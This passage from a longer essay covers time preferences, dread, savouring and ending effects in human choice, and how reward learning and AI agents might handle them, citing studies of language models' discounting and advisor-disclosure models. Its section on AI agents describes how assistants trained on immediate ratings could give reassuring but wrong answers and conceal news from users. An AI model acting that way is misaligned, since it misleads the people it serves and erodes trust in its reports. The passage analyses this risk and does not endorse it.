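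If the van shown drives perfectly and there is no discounting, the drive towards the destination is worth −3 + 48 = 45 and the drive away −3 + 45 = 42. The gap is 3, half the gap in regret, because SP3O does not subtract the value of the starting position. SP3O predicts that people choose the drive towards the destination about 95% of the time.

The labeller's guess matters less when clips are longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guess has a weight of 0.96 for a five-step clip and 0.61 for a fifty-step clip. But longer clips yield fewer comparisons for the same viewing time. In a simulated running task, the best clip length rose as the number of steps available for labelling increased, as Assmus and colleagues had predicted.

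At the longest time limits tested, SP3O outperformed three other methods on each of the three simulated robots with at least one clip length. The simulated labellers in those tests followed the model's assumption, but used the actual later rewards instead of a guess. The results show that the method works if people judge this way, and the evidence that they do comes from studies such as the one by Knox and colleagues.

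When people judge language models, they usually compare two complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers start from the same point and nothing follows them, and Knox and colleagues show that the partial return and regret models then make identical predictions. If the order of parts within a finished answer affects people's judgements, that effect would have to come from memory or a taste for improvement. Expectations about what comes next matter again when people judge unfinished work, such as half a proof.

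Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge such partial reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the alternatives were. Their method, RePO, trains a language model to reduce regret. On a test of general instructions judged by GPT-4 Turbo, a small model trained with RePO had a length-adjusted win rate of 55%, compared with 33% for direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. A third method, which builds in loss aversion, reached 52% and did better than RePO on some other tests.

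In one experiment, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (short pieces of text), including the answer, from correct solutions to mathematics problems and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised the smaller model's score on school mathematics from 72.6% to 77.7% with DPO, but barely changed it with RePO (80.5% to 80.3%). They conclude that RePO already treats unfinished work as worse, while DPO has to learn this from examples. The data came from language models and answer checks, so the experiment does not measure how people respond to endings. It does show that an ending can deserve extra weight, here because it contains the answer.

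### An error or a value

Whether teaching labellers to ignore order removes an error depends on why they were paying attention to it.

If labellers judge this way because they forget parts of a clip, there is a strong case for correcting the effect. A labeller who watches a van for a few seconds is supposed to report on all of its behaviour, including the parts they forgot. Researchers can address the forgetting with looped videos and still pictures, without telling labellers what to value.

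Expectations are harder to dismiss, because a labeller who prefers the car that avoided the wall is using real information about what comes next. Telling labellers to consider only immediate outcomes would discard this information. If the expectation is wrong, showing the labeller how the agent really behaves corrects the mistake and keeps the information.

A preference for improvement may be part of what the person wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could reasonably say that they did not change people's values, because they had supplied the values themselves as a list of prices to add up. No such list exists when someone compares two plans for their own holiday. Telling that person to add up the values of the separate days assumes that the value of a holiday is the sum of its days, which is the point in dispute. If they comply, the labels will fit the partial return model well, and the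 developer will have no sign that the labels leave out part of what the person wants.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest avoiding this loss by collecting several sets of labels under different instructions. For the holiday, the developer could ask the person which plan has the better days, taken one at a time, and also which plan they would rather have. If the person rates the days in both plans equally but prefers the plan with the best day last, the developer can record that preference about order separately. The person could then see both answers and say whether they stand by the difference.

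## Time preferences and ending effects in AI systems

Language models learn from text people wrote and then, in most cases, from people's judgements of their answers. They could pick up human feelings about order and waiting at either stage. But a model can describe a preference, imitate it or apply it for a user, and doing one of these well is little evidence that it can do the others.

In Loewenstein's survey, 84% of the undergraduates postponed the French dinner when they would be eating at home on the third weekend. Suppose a user called Priya has told the model she would rather have it first.

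| What the model does | Request | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the preference | How many students would postpone the French dinner? | About 84% |
| Imitates it | Answer as one of the students might | Postpones it in about 84 of 100 runs |
| Applies it for a user | Book Priya's French dinner | Books the first weekend |

A model that imitates the students when it should be applying Priya's preference books the wrong weekend, however well it knows the research. (Whether an assistant should always do what Priya prefers is a separate question.)

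### Choosing between sooner and later money

Nearly all the evidence on language models comes from choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models from six companies eight choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. Each model had to name the question at which it would first choose to wait, and the researchers converted its answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

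They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The difference between the average discount factors under the two instructions, which they call manipulability, can be at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to this maximum. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Others, such as grok-3, gave the same answer on every trial.

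DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini also became less patient when told to imagine living through a national disaster, and more patient when given the role of a finance minister. No model became more or less patient when told that it was a person in Iran, the USA or Europe. Mazyaki and colleagues treat this as a gap in personalisation, but it is a fault only if people in those places would answer differently from one another.

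The task measures patience only crudely, because the most patient score is consistent with every ordinary interest rate and some much higher ones. A model gets that score by switching at the second question, which means it prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week. It could have that preference at any discount rate up to about 1.7% a week, which compounds to more than 140% a year.

The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers. A DeepSeek model's first explanation for switching at the seventh question was that the extra 6 cents now justified the wait. When pressed, it answered that it had no preferences of its own and had used "a model of common human decision-making". If so, it was imitating people, but such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Only Grok's explanation mentioned a discount rate, and its calculation treated the two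 payments as two weeks apart instead of three.

Other studies differ on how orderly these choices are. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) had models choose, on a user's behalf, between money now and more money later. Most of the recent models were consistent, and 36 variations of the prompt made little difference. Of these tests, this one comes closest to testing whether a model can apply a preference, but its score measures the model's default tradeoff rather than its ability to follow a particular user's. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), by contrast, most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew.

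Some models' time preferences resemble people's. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 immediately or a different sum after one to sixty months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which researchers often use to describe human choices, and larger models fitted it better than smaller ones. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models at the patient end of the range. Four of the seven had discount factors above 1, meaning that they valued later money more than the same sum now, which the study treats as incoherent. Savouring could explain such a preference for a later dinner, but the study's reading is more plausible for money, which a person could take now and save.

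### Finding a time preference inside a model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce these choices. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with 36 layers of computation.

The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that read the activity in one layer. At layer 26, a probe could tell short-term from long-term content 99.2% of the time. But a probe shows only that a layer contains the information, and the model may not use it. To test whether it does, they ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second answer moved towards the first run's answer. The largest effect came from the attention component of layer 24, which brings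 in information from earlier words.

The different methods agreed on layers 17 to 35, about half the model. These layers also carry unrelated information, such as whether a chain of arithmetic contains an error. The study narrows down where the choice forms but does not find a part of the model that deals only with time.

The researchers then tried to change the preference by adding the probe's long-term direction to the model's activations while it ran. This worked best at layers 19 to 22 and poorly at layer 26, where the probe had been most accurate. At the strongest setting, the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one rose from about 1.2:1 to about 4:1.

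Steering also changed the advice the model wrote. Another language model rated 13 answers per setting from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). Steering towards the long term moved the average rating by up to 2.7 points, and steering towards the short term moved it by up to 5.7. The model wrote about resilience and shared purpose in long-term answers and about urgent steps in short-term ones. Slightly stronger steering made the text incoherent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and they did not check the ratings against human ones. More strategic vocabulary also doesn't show that the model is more willing to wait.

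### How stable the preference is

The same study measured patience in two related models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. It estimated k, the measure of impatience in the 1 + kD formula that Andrade and Hackenberg used, where D is the delay in days. The table shows how much the result for Qwen3-4B depended on the method.

| Who chose, and how | k | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard list of 27 choices | 0.0025 | $80 |
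| Qwen3-4B, raising the later sum until it switched | 0.018 (median) | $36 |
| The same, with written reasoning first | 0.037 (median) | $21 |
| People in an earlier study, standard list | 0.013 | $43 |

The model looked about five times as patient as people on the standard list, but less patient than people when the researchers searched for its switching points. Even the $21 figure overstates its patience, because with written reasoning the model switched on only 10 of the 27 questions. On one of the other 17, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week because it would have "immediate access to the money".

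In the human data, people dependent on heroin were about twice as impatient as the comparison group. Qwen3-8B failed to imitate this impatience when it played such a person and reasoned first. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions and wrote about building better habits for recovery. It seems to have drawn on advice about how people in recovery ought to choose.

Finally, the researchers gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, often with a deadline. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum can arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 still chose the larger sum about half the time, because it nearly always chose whichever option was listed first. Swapping the order reversed its answer in at least 94% of pairs. Several larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

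The order of the options also affected larger models' choices. With no deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option every time it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. The 62% average therefore mostly reflects the order of the options rather than a mild preference for waiting.

### A peak bias without human data

Reinforcement learning agents can acquire time preferences without copying people. The simplest example is the discount factor, which makes an agent impatient by design. Tannira and Bettencourt say that designers choose it mostly for computational convenience. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference that no designer chose.

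Their agent learned to predict the total discounted reward of two ten-step paths. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total is 16.05 for the steady path and 12.81 for the peak path.

The agent used a learning rule called TD(λ), for temporal difference learning. At each step, the agent compares its previous prediction of future reward with the reward it just received plus its new prediction, and uses the difference to correct its predictions. It also uses a record called an eligibility trace to apply part of each correction to earlier states. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how far back the corrections reach, from the latest state only (λ = 0) to the whole path (λ = 1).

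When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.5, the agent valued the peak path more highly than the steady one under plain stochastic gradient descent, which multiplies every correction by the same fixed step size. This preference disappeared with RMSprop, which scales each correction down when recent ones have been large.

Veselý and colleagues attribute the bias to the neural network's use of the same weights to make predictions for many states. If the agent initially predicts zero reward, a reward of 10 changes those weights five times as much as a reward of 2, and the change also affects its predictions for other states. The reward function is correct and contains no human judgements, so the mistake lies entirely in what the agent learned. Someone who inferred the agent's reward from its choices could wrongly conclude that its designers valued intense moments.

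The researchers present this as a possible origin of the human peak-end rule. The evidence is thin, since they tested one small task with a network of 16 hidden units. Their training formula may also give early rewards more weight, because it multiplies the squared error by another factor of λ at each step. With λ at 0.3, the third step counts over 4,000 times as much as the tenth, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about endings. An agent that had learned only the first four rewards on each path would value the peak path at 9.0 and the steady path at 7.4.

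Slow learning about later steps can be only part of the explanation, because it would make the agent undervalue the steady path, whereas Veselý and colleagues report that the agent overvalued the peak path. Moving the peak to the eighth step would help separate the two effects.

Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula, which does not shrink later errors in this way. They say RMSprop and the similar method Adam are the most common choices in reinforcement learning, so the conditions that produced the bias are unusual in practice. However, they prove that adding a changing step size to an eligibility trace alters what the agent learns in total. Veselý and colleagues used a formula meant to be equivalent to a trace, so it is unclear whether RMSprop would remove the bias in an agent that uses a trace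 to learn as it goes along.

### Improving series, savouring and dread

No published experiment appears to directly test whether language models prefer improving series, or whether their choices show savouring or dread. Two older studies come close.

*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology tests for language models, includes choices such as paying $500 now or $550 in a year. The later payment is sometimes as low as $505, but it is always larger than the immediate one. A model that minimizes its losses would therefore pay now, so choosing to pay now isn't evidence of dread. A test for dread would have to make the later payment equal or smaller, as Hardisty and colleagues did in their mealworm question.

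*Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) asked two early models, LLaMa and Alpaca, to judge the overall sentiment of a text by its most intense and final sentences. The most intense sentence had more influence than average on their answers, but the final one had too little. The experiment tests whether a model can use the peak-end rule when a prompt calls for it, so it doesn't show whether models favour good endings without being prompted to.

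The dinner surveys would be easy to adapt for AI models. Experimenters would need to swap the order in which the options appear, since a model that favors whichever option is listed second could seem to prefer improving sequences. They would also need new events and numbers, because a model may have been trained on the original articles and could repeat the published result. Even if a model consistently took its losses early, that would not show that it felt anything while waiting.

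To test whether a model can apply these preferences, experimenters could give it a group of users, half of whom say they like to save the best for last and half of whom say they like to have it first. The score would be the share of the first group whose best event the model books last, minus the same share for the second group. A model that booked the French dinner late for 84% of users, whatever they had asked for, would score zero even though it matched Loewenstein's survey.

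## Choosing and informing on another person's behalf

Parents, carers and doctors often decide when someone else will go through something painful. In *Social discounting of pain*, Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested whether people hurry such events for others as they do for themselves. They asked 67 online workers to imagine an injection into the bone marrow that would hurt for half an hour and prevent dementia later in life. The injection would work equally well at any time in the next ten years.

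Participants chose between an injection this week and one that was four weeks to eight years away. One injection always had a pain level of 5 out of 10, and the other's pain level ranged from 1 to 9. Participants chose for themselves and for an acquaintance, the 50th person on an imagined list of the 100 people closest to them.

The researchers scored the choices on a scale from −1 (always taking the later pain) to 1 (always taking the sooner pain), with 0 meaning no preference. The average was 0.42 both for the participants themselves and for the acquaintance (p = 0.91). In both cases, people took the later pain about 29% of the time, averaged over the range of delays. The sample was too small to rule out a slight difference between the two.

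Equal averages do not show that participants knew what their acquaintances wanted. Nobody asked the acquaintances, and the participants may have relied on their own preferences. In the 2013 experiment with real shocks, about a third of participants either ignored timing or tended to prefer later pain, so anyone who assumes that others want to get pain over with will often be wrong.

The result may also depend on who the other person is. In another part of the 2020 study, participants decided whether they or someone else would have the painful injection. They gave the pain to the person closest to them in 40% of choices, to the fifth closest in 50% and to the 45th in 57%. In *Dreading the pain of others?*, Story, Chowdhury and colleagues ran two further experiments in which 130 people set the intensity and delay of pain for themselves or someone else. They conclude that people who try to spare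 others pain underestimate dread. An AI agent that learned from decisions people make for one another could learn the same error.

The 2020 study also raises doubt about whether "dread" is the right word. In the model that best fit people's choices for themselves, waiting made a pain worse by an amount that grew with the delay but not with the pain. If a year's wait added 2 points to any pain, a person would accept a pain of up to 3 today to avoid a 1 in a year, and up to 10 to avoid an 8. If dread instead added a quarter of the coming pain, the limits would be 1.25 and 10. Dread did grow with the pain, however, in the model that best fit the data from real shocks. Story and colleagues suggest that people who hurry pain may be partly impatient in general. To the extent that they are, an agent couldn't make the wait easier by reassuring them about how little a procedure would hurt.

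### An adviser who cares about feelings

A doctor who chooses a date or a treatment usually knows more than the patient, and the choice gives some of that knowledge away. Kőszegi (2006), in *Emotional Agency*, models what happens when the patient has hopes and fears and the doctor wants only what is best for the patient. The patient's well-being is

w × (the health they expect) + (1 − w) × (the health they get)

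where w is the weight on feelings. The doctor knows the patient's prospects but cannot prove them, and so can only recommend a treatment. The patient knows how doctors behave and draws the right conclusions from the recommendation.

Suppose a patient's prospects are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Aggressive treatment is best for prospects above 50, and palliative care, which aims at comfort, for those below. The wrong treatment leaves the patient worse off by twice the distance between their prospects and 50. Feelings count for half of well-being (w = 0.5).

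A patient who expects an accurate recommendation will expect a health of 75 after hearing "aggressive treatment" and 25 after hearing "palliative care." If the patient's prospects are 40, aggressive treatment would lower their health by 20 points, but recommending it would raise their hopes by 50 points. Since health and feelings count equally, the caring doctor recommends aggressive treatment.

Patients can work this out, so the recommendation becomes less reassuring. The doctor's cutoff for recommending aggressive treatment settles where the two considerations balance:

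w × (gain in expected health from the better news) = (1 − w) × (health lost through the wrong treatment)

In the example, this happens at prospects of about 28.

| | Accurate advice | Advice from the caring doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor recommends aggressive treatment above | 50 | 28 |
| Health the patient expects after "aggressive" | 75 | 58 |
| Health the patient expects after "palliative" | 25 | 14 |
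| Average health | 50 | 45 |
| Average feelings | 50 | 45 |

Both recommendations are now worse news than before, because patients with prospects between 28 and 50 have moved from the palliative group, where they were the healthiest, to the aggressive group, where they are the sickest. Aggressive treatment is wrong for them, so the doctor's attempt to make each patient feel better has lowered the patients' average health. Their average feelings fall by the same amount, because their expectations are right on average.

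The problem gets worse as feelings become more important. With w at a quarter, the cutoff is 42 and average well-being is 49. With w at three quarters, the cutoff is 6 and the average is 31. The problem eases when the stakes for health are higher. If the wrong treatment did five times as much harm to health in the original example, the cutoff would be 45 and the average about 49.

The distortion also depends on what the action reveals. Kőszegi gives the example of a power cut after which engineers can restore the supply soon, whatever the cause. The right repair doesn't reveal how well things will turn out, so nobody has a reason to choose a different one. It is also easier to advise a patient honestly when the patient doesn't know which treatment goes with bad news.

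Matters can be worse when the agent acts directly instead of giving advice, because the people affected cannot refuse the agent's decision as a patient can refuse advice that is too distorted to be useful. Kőszegi describes an army whose commanders will fight for a city when they are confident of winning. Withdrawal therefore signals weakness, so to protect morale they also fight in most cases where they should withdraw. The soldiers realise that morale is probably the only reason for fighting, so their morale suffers anyway. The army could do better by committing to surrender the city in every case, even though this would ignore everything its commanders know.

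These results assume that people realize the agent may mislead them and interpret its advice accordingly. If the patients in the first example took every recommendation at face value, the doctor would use a cutoff of 25. Average health would fall to 44, but average feelings would rise to about 63, putting overall well-being at 53, compared with 50 under accurate advice. The patients would therefore gain from the deception by the model's measure of well-being, so any objection to it has to rest on something outside the model.

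### News, silence and proof

Sometimes the doctor can show the patient a test result. In *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) ask how much a caring expert should then reveal. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, describe their model, in which a patient is about to have an operation that may be low-risk or high-risk. The patient has no decision to make, so the news affects only their feelings before the operation. For a patient who would rather not know, these are

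ap − b(p − ½)²

where p is the probability the patient gives to the low-risk operation, a measures how much they value good news, and b measures how much they dislike certainty. For a patient who wants to know, the minus sign before b becomes a plus. The table uses a = 4, b = 4 and an even chance of each operation.

| Patient | Learns it is low-risk | Learns it is high-risk | Average if always told | Never told |
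|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather not know | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wants to know | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The doctor should tell the second patient everything and the first patient nothing. But when the operation turns out to be low-risk, telling the first patient raises their feelings from 2 to 3, so a caring doctor will want to tell them. The patient knows this and takes silence to mean that the operation is high-risk. Silence then feels as bad as bad news, and the patient's average falls to 1, although the doctor and patient would both prefer a policy of silence that gives 2. With this formula, the doctor isn't tempted to share good news only if b is at least twice a, in which case even good news makes the patient feel no better.

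Caplin and Leahy show that a utility function inferred from choices in the standard way cannot determine how much an expert, such as a doctor, should say. One reason is that the doctor has to consider how the patient would feel while believing something the doctor knows to be false. Patients cannot knowingly choose a false belief, so their choices do not show how much they would value one. Reward learning has the same limitation when it relies on people's choices.

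Kőszegi also considers a doctor who might not know the result, which makes silence easier to maintain. Suppose prospects again range from 0 to 100, there is no treatment to choose, and the doctor has an even chance of having seen the result. The doctor then shares any result above 41 and hides the rest, and a patient who hears nothing expects 41 on average. If the doctor has seen the result 90% of the time, the patient is more suspicious of silence, and the doctor hides only results below 24. A doctor who is certain to have the result reveals everything.

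People do not fully follow this logic. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a laboratory game in which players disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was less favourable. Withholding can benefit a player only if the other player treats silence as better news than it is.

When the patient also has to choose a treatment, the doctor's silence can lead to a serious mistake. Kőszegi shows that the doctor may then reveal good news and very bad news but withhold news in between. His example is a wife who doesn't mention her husband's minor irresponsibility, to spare his feelings, but is blunt once it threatens the marriage.

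Another solution is to limit what anyone finds out. Schweizer and Szech (2016), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, study people who avoid precise genetic tests because they fear a bad result. They find that tests which reveal only part of the information are typically best for these people. If the laboratory never produces the precise result, the doctor also can't be tempted to share it when it is good.

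### When the agent is an AI system

These models describe doctors, governments and managers, but any agent whose objective includes how a person feels faces the same temptation. If a developer trains an assistant on ratings that users give straight after each answer, a reassuring answer can earn a high rating before the user finds out whether it was right. Leaving feelings out of the objective would not remove the problem entirely. Kőszegi points out that fear can affect a patient's health and whether they follow advice, so even a doctor who cares only about health has a reason to manage that fear.

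An agent that books appointments can reveal news through the dates it offers. If a hospital's scheduling agent usually offers scans next month but offers one patient a scan tomorrow, that patient will suspect that something is seriously wrong. An agent that tried to avoid frightening patients would offer too few urgent scans, and patients who learned of this would find the urgent scans it still offered even more frightening.

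Concealing dates may not prevent dread. An agent that told people about an injection only on the morning it was due would spare trusting people days of worry. But those who knew about the practice would have to wonder every morning whether an injection was due that day. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, men found an even chance of a shock slightly more upsetting than a certain one.

An AI developer may be better placed than a doctor to commit to accurate advice. Kőszegi notes that professional norms can help doctors do this, but that the conditions for a treatment are often hard to describe in advance, and that people consult experts for exactly those cases. A developer can run one version of an agent on thousands of test cases, publish how often its recommendations were accurate, and use that version for millions of people. In the first example, average well-being would rise from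 45 to 50 if patients could trust a cutoff of 50.

The commitment works only if people believe it. A developer can change the agent quickly, and a published average could hide bias in the few cases where the news is bad. Outside auditors would have to test those cases separately and check that people are using the version they tested. Bias in a widely used model would also do more harm than a doctor's habits, which affect one practice. It would affect everyone who relies on the model for advice and, once known, make the model's accurate recommendations harder to trust.

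A single policy for millions of people would also ignore the difference between the two patients in Caplin and Leahy's model. Software could let each patient choose beforehand. The one who would rather not know could tell the agent to withhold results of a certain kind, whether good or bad, which in the example raises that patient's average from 1 to 2. The agent would then have to avoid revealing those results through anything else it did, including the dates it offered.

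An AI agent has a disclosure policy even if nobody chose one. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) argues that the rules by which doctors disclose information influence patients' decisions every day, even when nobody designed them. An AI agent's silence may reveal more than a doctor's. A patient can believe that a doctor has not yet heard from the laboratory, but a user who knows that an agent reads every message and test result has little reason to think it is uninformed. In the example above, this difference lowers the cutoff below which results are hidden from 41 to 24.

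### Do people know what they are delegating?

In Kőszegi's model, patients know exactly how their doctor behaves. Recent studies have begun to measure how well people understand AI agents, but they use money, lotteries and survey questions. No agent in the studies below has to schedule something a person is dreading or looking forward to, so how well people could delegate that choice remains untested.

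The closest evidence on timing comes from He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. In January 2025 they asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices and then to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. One question was how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days, with each token worth a tenth of a cent. People answered 300 on average and predicted that the chatbot would answer 282. The chatbot, GPT-4o, answered 175.

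Someone who delegated this choice would therefore get a far more patient agent than they expected. People also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. For every 10 extra tokens a person wanted, their prediction for the model was 4.6 tokens higher, and people with more experience of AI did this no less. GPT-4o is an old model and had no information about the users, so a current, personalised agent might come closer to what they wanted. But He and colleagues expect the projection to persist with better models, because people with different tastes would still be making predictions about the same answer.

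In a later experiment, a different group of 300 people predicted what other humans would choose. On the same question, participants predicted 5.7 more tokens for every 10 extra tokens they wanted themselves. If people project their feelings about pain similarly, that could explain why participants in the 2020 pain study hurried an acquaintance's injection as much as their own.

He and colleagues also show that a better agent can leave people worse off. Suppose a person's loss from a decision is the square of the error, and they lose 1 on average if they decide without studying the details. They notice only half of an AI agent's bias. If the agent is always off by 2.1, they think it is off by 1.05 and expect a loss of 1.10, so they decide for themselves. If a better agent is always off by 1.9, they think it is off by 0.95 and expect a loss of 0.90, so they hand over the decision and lose 3.61.

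Giving the agent information about the user should help. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared two ways of doing so. They had 267 Americans make 13 choices between two lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then make 13 similar choices. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict the later choices.

| What the agent received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
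|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

Two of the harder choices were enough to match the written instructions. Claude's description did nearly as well as the choices, so words could convey most of what mattered, but people had trouble finding them. Choices had the largest advantage for people who often broke the rules of expected utility, for instance by switching from a safe option to a risky one when the chance of winning each fell by the same proportion. People were poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% chose it, which is not significantly better than guessing.

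The agent's design also matters when a person's instructions conflict with their choices. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of such conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Two people who gave different assistants the same information about themselves could therefore get different decisions.

Lotteries may be a poor guide to dread. People can easily say that they want to get unpleasant things over with, so written instructions might do better than they did here. Choices about timing also change with the wording of the question, as in Frederick and Loewenstein's ketchup survey, so an agent that learned from two such choices could learn mostly about the wording. Ellis and Huang measured success by whether the agent predicted people's later choices, which would not show whether those people were happier while they waited.

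People also differ in which tasks they want to hand over. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine tasks, each from a different area of life, by how much of the task they would want a fully capable AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| Area | Average rating | Wanted no AI involvement |
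|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10% |
| Communication | 2.37 | – |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 19% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 32% |

Medicine and physical health averaged 1.95, and only 10% of the answers there favoured handing over the whole task. People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the agent, and less when they worried that delegating would make life less exciting or fulfilling. That worry could include losing the pleasure of planning a holiday, but the survey had no question about savouring.

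An agent would most often have to deal with dread when scheduling, a task many respondents were happy to delegate. In 77% of the answers about how the AI should handle appointments, respondents asked it to act for them. Some still wanted to make the final decision, including one who wanted the AI to find times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Across all the tasks, respondents explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say in only 9% of the answers, although Wheeler and colleagues asked an open question and did not ask everyone directly whether they wanted these.

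Asking for approval can reveal the news. A patient who is asked to confirm a biopsy for tomorrow morning learns that someone thinks it is urgent. An agent could avoid this by asking, before there is any result, how soon the patient would want an appointment of that kind.

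## Whether an AI agent should follow these preferences

Nora asks her assistant to book a painful dental procedure and a dinner at a restaurant she has wanted to try for years, both within the next thirty days. Both places have openings every day. The assistant also manages her calendar, so it can tell her each date in advance or wait until that morning.

Suppose the dinner is worth 10 to her and the procedure −8. In Loewenstein's model, with the same vividness and fading rate as before, a one-day wait adds 9% to an event's effect, a fifteen-day wait adds 48% and a thirty-day wait adds 50%. The last column of the table adds up all these feelings without discounting. The middle column gives the score of an ordinary agent that counts only the two events and discounts them by 1% a day.

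| Schedule | Ordinary agent's score | Nora's total, with savouring and dread |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner tomorrow, procedure on day 30, both dates known | 4.0 | −1.1 |
| Procedure tomorrow, dinner on day 30, both dates known | −0.5 | 6.3 |
| The same dates, neither known | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| The same dates, only the dinner known | −0.5 | 7.0 |

The ordinary agent would pick the first schedule, which is the worst for Nora. An agent that maximised her feelings would pick the last and keep the procedure secret.

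### The case for following them

The simplest argument for booking the procedure early is that waiting for it is unpleasant. People in Hardisty's survey expected a wait like this to be very unpleasant. They may have been wrong, but Loewenstein cites evidence that doesn't depend on predictions. In experiments, rats waiting for a shock had a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure, and in another experiment, rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a moderately delayed one. If the assistant counts half an hour in the dentist's chair, it should probably also count three weeks of worry.

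The assistant also has reason to defer to Nora's judgement, because the choice is about her own tooth and her own schedule and affects hardly anyone else. This reason applies even when the first argument favors a different choice. Suppose she asks for dinner tomorrow and the procedure on day 30. The −1.1 in the table is only an estimate of her feelings, and she may know herself better than the assistant does. The assistant can mention that many people find such a wait hard, then book what she asked for.

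### Temporal neutrality

Many philosophers think it is irrational to care about an event's timing in itself. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now", and John Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Both accepted that a later event may deserve less weight because it is less certain, but not just because it is later. The procedure will hurt as much on day 30 as tomorrow, so on this view Nora seems to have no reason to care which comes first.

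But the principle is about how much weight to give feelings, and the last column of the table already satisfies it, because a unit of worry counts the same on all thirty days. The dates matter because they change how much worry and pleasure there is. Rawls himself believed that a plan of life with rising expectations is usually better than a declining one, partly because he thought the pleasures of anticipation were more intense than those of memory.

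Neutrality limits how much extra pain dread can justify. If Nora's choice is between tomorrow and day 15, the pain and dread of the later procedure total 11.8. A procedure tomorrow that hurt 35% more would be equally bad for her. If she would accept one that hurt three times as much, either her dread is much stronger than in the model or she is giving weight to the date itself. Some of Story and colleagues' participants chose the sooner shocks no matter how much more they hurt. If Nora did the same, an assistant should at least point out how much extra pain she is accepting.

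People also seem to care less about pain once it is over. Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a patient who wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a painful one-hour operation later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, although that means more pain in total. A strictly neutral planner would reject that preference. It could still count Nora's relief at having the procedure behind her, if she actually feels it.

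### Choices that change with the question

If Nora's answer depends on the wording of the question, as people's answers did in the ketchup survey, it is unclear which answer the assistant should follow. But if Frederick and Loewenstein are right that different questions bring different motives to mind, both answers can reflect real reasons. A change in her answer also doesn't show that her dread isn't real, because how the assistant worded its question at the start won't affect how she feels on the tenth day of waiting.

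The objection is a bigger problem for the argument from authority, because an assistant can't defer to a judgement that Nora hasn't yet formed. It could ask her in two ways, first offering two finished schedules and then letting her place both events on an empty calendar. If her answers match, it can book with some confidence, and otherwise it can show her both answers and let her decide. This takes a minute, which is reasonable for a painful procedure but not worthwhile for a haircut.

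### Better endings

Suppose the dentist offers to add five minutes of milder discomfort to the end of the procedure. The cold-water experiment suggests that Nora would remember the visit as less bad, although she would have suffered more. An assistant that learned from her reviews of past appointments would favour the longer procedure.

A better memory of an event can still be worth having. In the randomised colonoscopy trial, patients who had the gentler ending were also slightly more likely to return for a repeat examination. If Nora remembers this visit less badly, she may dread the next one less. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a baseball fan who expects to remember a double-header mainly by its second game, and so hopes the star pitcher will play in that one. They think this motive is probably rare, but it involves no mistake.

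So the assistant shouldn't add the five minutes just because Nora will thank it later. It should tell her that the longer version involves more discomfort but will probably leave a better memory, and let her choose. She would then know more than many of the students in the cold-water study did. Ending the month with the dinner is an easier case because it improves the memory without adding pain.

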